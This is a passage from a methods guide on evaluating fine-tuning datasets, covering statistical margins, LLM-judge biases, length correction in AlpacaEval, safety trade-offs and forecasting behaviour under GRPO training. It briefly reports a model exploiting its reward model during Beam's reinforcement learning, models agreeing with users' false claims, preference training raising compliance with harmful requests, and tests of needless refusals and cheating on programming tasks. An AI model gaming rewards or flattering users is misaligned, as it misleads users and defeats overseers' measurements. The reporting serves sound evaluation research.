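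When Ma and colleagues compared human-written and model-written prompts, they used the same number of examples for each. They also sampled five answers to each test question and reported how much the scores varied. This captures random variation in a model's answers but not in its training, where factors such as the order of the examples affect the result. Training each copy three times with different random seeds gives a rough idea of the variation from training.

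The test prompts should come from real users whose conversations the builder set aside before making the dataset. Raters shouldn't know which model wrote which answer, and the software should randomize the order of the answers. It also helps to include some comparisons of a model with itself, a null test that *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses. If one set of answers clearly beats another from the same model, something is wrong with the procedure.

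### How many comparisons a result needs

The 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), the same formula as for auditing a collection, except that p is now the win rate and n is the number of independent comparisons without ties. A win rate of 56% over 400 comparisons has a margin of 4.9 points, so the true rate probably lies between 51% and 61%. The new dataset is probably better, but its advantage could be tiny. Halving the margin requires four times as many comparisons, so a margin of 2 points near 50% takes about 2,400.

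This calculation is worth doing before hiring anyone. If the true win rate is 56%, a test with 400 comparisons has only about a two in three chance of producing an interval entirely above 50%. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 540 comparisons. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, includes a similar calculation and corrects for testing many models at once. Without a correction, ten independent tests of datasets that are no different from the old one have a 40% chance of producing at least one apparently significant difference.

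Ties allow the same votes to look better or worse. Suppose, with invented figures, that the new model wins 184 comparisons, ties 80 and loses 136:

| Treatment of ties | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Count each as half a win | 56% |
| Leave them out | 57.5% |
| Report "wins or ties" | 66% |

### Repeated prompts and raters

Four hundred votes are often worth fewer than 400 independent comparisons. If five people vote on each of 80 prompts, they all see the same two answers and tend to agree, so each extra vote adds less information. A standard adjustment multiplies the variance by

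$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

where m is the number of votes per prompt and ρ is the correlation between votes on the same prompt. With m = 5 and an invented correlation of 0.3, the variance is 2.2 times as large, and the margin grows from 4.9 to 7.2 points. The interval around 56% now runs from 49% to 63%, so the result could easily be chance.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for grouped data like this, but many evaluations don't use them. *A Calibrated Instrument* cites a 2026 finding by Messing that typical reported standard errors are 40 to 60% too small. By that estimate, a reported margin of error of 3 points should be 5 to 7.5 points.

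A computer can also estimate the margin by resampling. It draws 80 prompts at random from the original 80, allowing repeats, and recalculates the win rate using all five votes for each prompt drawn. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of these win rates gives the interval. Reflection AI used 10,000 such resamples to compare versions of Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* warns that these intervals leave out variation between training runs and systematic grading errors.

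Raters have habits, such as always choosing the shorter answer. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for each rater's behavior across items raised the recommended number of raters from 40 to 100 on one dataset. Giving separate groups of raters their own batches added further variation. It is therefore better for many people to each judge a small number of randomly assigned prompts than for a few people to judge hundreds.

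### How MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and Arena work

Because human votes cost so much, most published comparisons rely on public tests. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, introduced two of the best known. These are their original designs, alongside AlpacaEval as it worked in 2024:

| | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
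| Prompts | 80 two-turn questions in eight categories | 805 instructions | Whatever users type |
| Who judges | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo | The user who asked |
| Compared with | Nothing; each reply gets a grade from 1 to 10 | GPT-4 Turbo's answer | Another anonymous model's answer |
| Score | Average of 160 grades | Average probability that the judge prefers the model | Rating based on wins and losses |

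An Arena user sends one message to two unnamed models, votes for a reply, and then learns which models wrote them. The ratings work as in chess, where the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other:

$$P(\text{A beats B})=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

Reflection AI built a private version in which an LLM judge compared Beam with six other models on 455 open-ended prompts. With GLM-5.2 fixed at 1,000, Beam scored about 1,044. Under the rating formula, that 44-point lead corresponds to a win rate of only about 56%.

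Human raters gave Beam a win rate of 56.3%, close to the 56.5% predicted by the private arena. The match is encouraging but partly luck. Reflection AI's regular rating rounds used 200 to 300 prompts, and if this one did too, its margin of error was about 6 points. In those rounds, five people rated each pair and the team averaged the three ratings that agreed most, which reduces noise but discards ratings from people with less common tastes.

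A public ranking is of limited use for comparing drafts of a dataset, because ranking the model trained on each draft takes many live votes. Voters also choose their own questions, which may not resemble what a builder's users ask.

### How often LLM judges agree with people

GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85% of MT-Bench comparisons in which neither chose a tie, while two experts agreed with each other on 81%. When ties counted, the figures were 66% and 63%. Most of the 58 experts were graduate students, so the results may not hold for other users.

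A judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other without having better taste. If three people split two to one, only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that picks the majority's choice agrees with two of the three people. *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) found the same effect when people compared political statements. Two human judgments of the same comparison matched 75.2% of the time. A judge that always picked the majority's choice would have matched 87.1% of the human judgments, and JEV, the automatic scorer being tested, matched 80.1%.

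Agreement also depends on how different the two models are. GPT-4 and people agreed about 70% of the time on closely matched models and nearly 100% of the time on very unequal ones. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) also found lower agreement when it compared only the best systems. Two drafts of a dataset usually produce similar models, so agreement will probably be closer to 70% when comparing them.

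If the judge's mistakes are random, they make the difference look smaller. Suppose people prefer the new model 60% of the time and the judge matches them on 70% of comparisons, whichever model they chose. The judge's win rate for the new model is then

$$0.6\times0.7+0.4\times0.3=0.54$$

Random mistakes can't reverse the ranking in a large enough test, but a consistent bias can.

A judge that agrees with people at first can also become less reliable as a builder optimizes for its scores. In Beam's first reinforcement-learning recipe, the rating on the private arena peaked early, then collapsed as the model learned to exploit the reward model. Reflection AI switched to stronger judges and comparison answers, then fixed ways of gaming the reward. Under the final recipe, the rating rose throughout training. Picking the best of twenty dataset drafts by one judge's score carries a milder version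 of the same risk, so people should check the winner.

### Order, style and self-preference

Language models used as judges can favor whichever answer comes first. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 two similar answers in both orders, it chose consistently only 65% of the time, and Claude-v1 did so 23.8% of the time. They suggested asking twice, with the order swapped, and counting a win only if the same answer won both times. But in *Judging the Judges*, swapping improved one judge by 4.7 percentage points on MT-Bench and made three judges worse by 6.5 to 11.1 points on deliberately misleading comparisons. A builder should test any such fix on examples that people have already judged.

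Older LLM judges often preferred padded answers. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing lists and added a reworded copy of each list, which contributed no new information. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4. *InspectorRAGet* (2024) reanalyzed the MT-Bench votes and found that answer length correlated strongly with win rate for the human experts as well as for GPT-4. Some of this is reasonable, since a longer answer often contains more useful information.

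Formatting and tone can have similar effects. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), judges reward a confident tone even when the content is wrong. One way to measure the effect of formatting is to remove headings, bold text and bullet points from both models' answers and repeat the comparison. If a win rate of 60% falls to 52%, most of the apparent improvement came from the formatting.

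The evidence that model judges prefer their own writing has become somewhat stronger. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4's win rate was 10% higher when GPT-4 was the judge than when people were, and Claude-v1's was 25% higher when it judged itself. But GPT-3.5 didn't favor itself, and the researchers thought they had too little data to be sure. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found that models judging answers about images also tended to score their own answers higher.

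A judge model may also give higher scores to models trained on its own output, as Hugging Face warned about GPT-4, so the judge should come from a different model family than the model that generated the training data.

Judges are also unreliable on questions they can't answer themselves, and on some that they can. GPT-4 accepted a wrong math answer in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 when it first solved the problem itself and used that solution as a reference.

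### Correcting for length

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if both models' answers were equally long. They used a regression to separate three influences on the judge's choice:

$$P(\text{win})=\text{logistic}\left(a+\phi\tanh\frac{\Delta}{s}+c_x\right)$$

In this simplified notation, a is the model's general advantage over the baseline, Δ is the difference in length, s is the standard deviation of that difference, and φ is the estimated effect of length. The last term, c_x, allows for some prompts being harder for one of the models. The tanh function levels off, so going from long to very long adds little. After fitting the equation to the judge's choices, they set the length term to zero and recalculate the win rate.

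Suppose, for illustration, that a is 0.2, φ is 0.8, c_x is 0, and the new model's answer is one standard deviation longer. The length term is then 0.8 × 0.76 = 0.61, and the predicted chance of winning is 69%. Setting the length term to zero lowers this to 55%, so most of the lead came from length.

The correction made AlpacaEval much harder to manipulate. Before it, one GPT-4 Turbo model's win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3% depending on whether the model was asked to be concise or detailed. Afterward, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The correlation with Chatbot Arena's rankings also rose from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though that improvement is less certain (p = 0.07).

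The length correction treats any advantage associated with length as undesirable, so it can penalize a model that wins by including a necessary warning. It also doesn't adjust for the effects of bullet points or flattery. Publishing win rates with and without the correction, along with average answer lengths, lets readers see how much the result depends on it.

### What to report beside preference

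Even a perfect measure of preference would miss other effects of a dataset. Zheng and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B on different amounts of ShareGPT data:

| Training data | MT-Bench | MMLU (knowledge) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.74 | 35.2 |
| 3,000 selected conversations | 5.95 | 37.3 |
| All conversations, 77 times as many tokens | 6.00 | 47.1 |

On MT-Bench, the judge scored the model trained on the small dataset almost the same as the model trained on the full one, but the small-dataset model scored 10 points lower on knowledge. Someone who looked only at MT-Bench would have thought the two datasets were equally good.

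A model can become less safe even as people prefer it more. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) described experiments by the research company Goodfire in which preference training improved Olmo's general abilities but made it more likely to comply with harmful requests. *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) found that across its training setups for agents, safer models were generally less helpful (R² = 0.77). Training for both at once led to the same trade-off.

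A results table should therefore include several measures. Here is an invented one:

| Measure | Old data | New data |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people | 44% | 56% |
| Factual questions answered correctly | 81% | 75% |
| Accepts a user's false claim | 12% | 23% |
| Complies with harmful requests | 4% | 4% |
| Refuses harmless requests | 9% | 3% |

The new model is more pleasant and refuses less, but it is wrong more often and agrees with mistaken users about twice as often, much like the models trained on uniformly warm answers. It might be acceptable for brainstorming party themes, but not for answering questions about medicines. Deciding in advance how much accuracy to give up makes it harder to explain away a bad result.

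Reflection AI rescales each of Beam's benchmark scores so that a weaker reference model gets 0 and a stronger one gets 1, averages within categories such as safety and instruction following, and then averages the categories. The overall average is convenient for comparing many versions, but it hides trade-offs because a gain in one category can cancel out a loss in another.

### Whether the effect survives later training

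Builders who plan to use preference tuning or reinforcement learning after SFT need to know whether the effects of the SFT data will last. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured the positions models took on 550 questions about subjects such as immigration. SFT on WildChat raised a small Llama model's share of neutral answers on immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. SFT on Alpaca hardly changed that share but raised the share of supportive answers by 15 points.

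They conclude that ordinary preference tuning rarely changes these positions, because the preferred and rejected answers usually take similar ones. Their figures are more mixed, with preference tuning moving the share of supportive answers on climate change by 1 to 27 points, depending on the algorithm. When they built preference pairs whose answers clearly disagreed, preference tuning could change a model's positions substantially.

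In June 2026, Google DeepMind reported that versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash with only pretraining and SFT behaved much like the released models on several safety tests. The tests covered unsafe answers, needless refusals and cheating on a programming task. The team had not expected this result and cautioned against assuming it holds for other model families.

Olmo 3 is one model family where an effect of SFT data seems not to last through later training. *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* found that safety-related values increased during SFT and decreased during DPO, mostly because the model became less willing to refuse. Whether an effect of SFT data lasts therefore depends in large part on what the later training rewards.

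### Forecasting a behavior through reinforcement learning

Reflection AI tried to predict such changes by measuring, right after SFT, how common a behavior is and how strongly the reward favors it. Beam's training used GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each prompt. An answer's advantage is how far its reward is above or below the group's average, in standard deviations, and training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely.

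Suppose a share π of answers use unnecessary headings, and those answers score g standard deviations higher than the rest. Their average advantage is g(1−π), and that of the other answers is −gπ. The push on each kind is proportional to its share multiplied by its advantage, so answers with headings go up by the same amount that the others go down. The gap between them therefore grows by twice that amount, which gives the equation from the discussion of Beam's mixture:

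$$\frac{dL}{dt}\approx 2\kappa\eta\,g\,\pi(1-\pi)$$

Here t counts training batches. With invented values of 0.05 for the recipe's constant κη, 1 for g and 0.10 for π, the log-odds L rise by 2 × 0.05 × 1 × 0.09 = 0.009 per batch. If that rate held for 50 batches, L would rise by 0.45, from −2.20 to −1.75, and the share of answers with headings would grow from 10% to about 15%. Other starting points give very different results:

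| Share after SFT | Effect on reward (g) | Approximate share after 50 batches |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +1 | 15% |
| 10% | 0 | 10% |
| 10% | −1 | 7% |
| 1% | +1 | 1.05% |

Reflection AI estimated π and g from a few dozen groups of scored answers and fitted κη on one completed run. The equation correctly predicted whether a misbehavior would grow or shrink under different reward functions. The team used these predictions to design filters and reward changes to discourage formulaic structure and unnecessary formatting.

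The correlation of 0.79 over 318 runs, mentioned earlier, belongs to the related equation for the reward itself:

$$\frac{dR}{dt}=\kappa\eta\,\sigma_R$$

R is the average reward, and σ_R is the standard deviation of rewards within a group. If all answers to a prompt earn the same reward, the model learns nothing from comparing them. A simpler predictor, the best reward the model could reach in several attempts, had a correlation of 0.46 with the actual gains, so it explained about 21% of their variation, compared with 62% for the equation. Reflection AI gives no such figure for the behavior equation, so that equation's accuracy is harder to judge.

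All 318 runs came from one laboratory, and many presumably shared data, code and starting models, so they are not 318 independent tests. Another developer would have to fit a new constant, and one who uses DPO would need a different equation. The forecast also assumes that g stays roughly the same, although a reward model may score a habit differently once most answers show it. If a behavior never appears in the model's answers after SFT, π is 0 and the equation predicts that further training will never produce it, which can't be right for every new behavior a model learns.

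The two measurements are still useful without the constant. A builder can sample 16 answers to each of 50 prompts, count how many of the 800 answers show the behavior, and check whether those answers earn more or less reward than the others. This indicates the likely direction of change. It doesn't replace a second round of human comparisons after the later training, because people may rank the final models differently.
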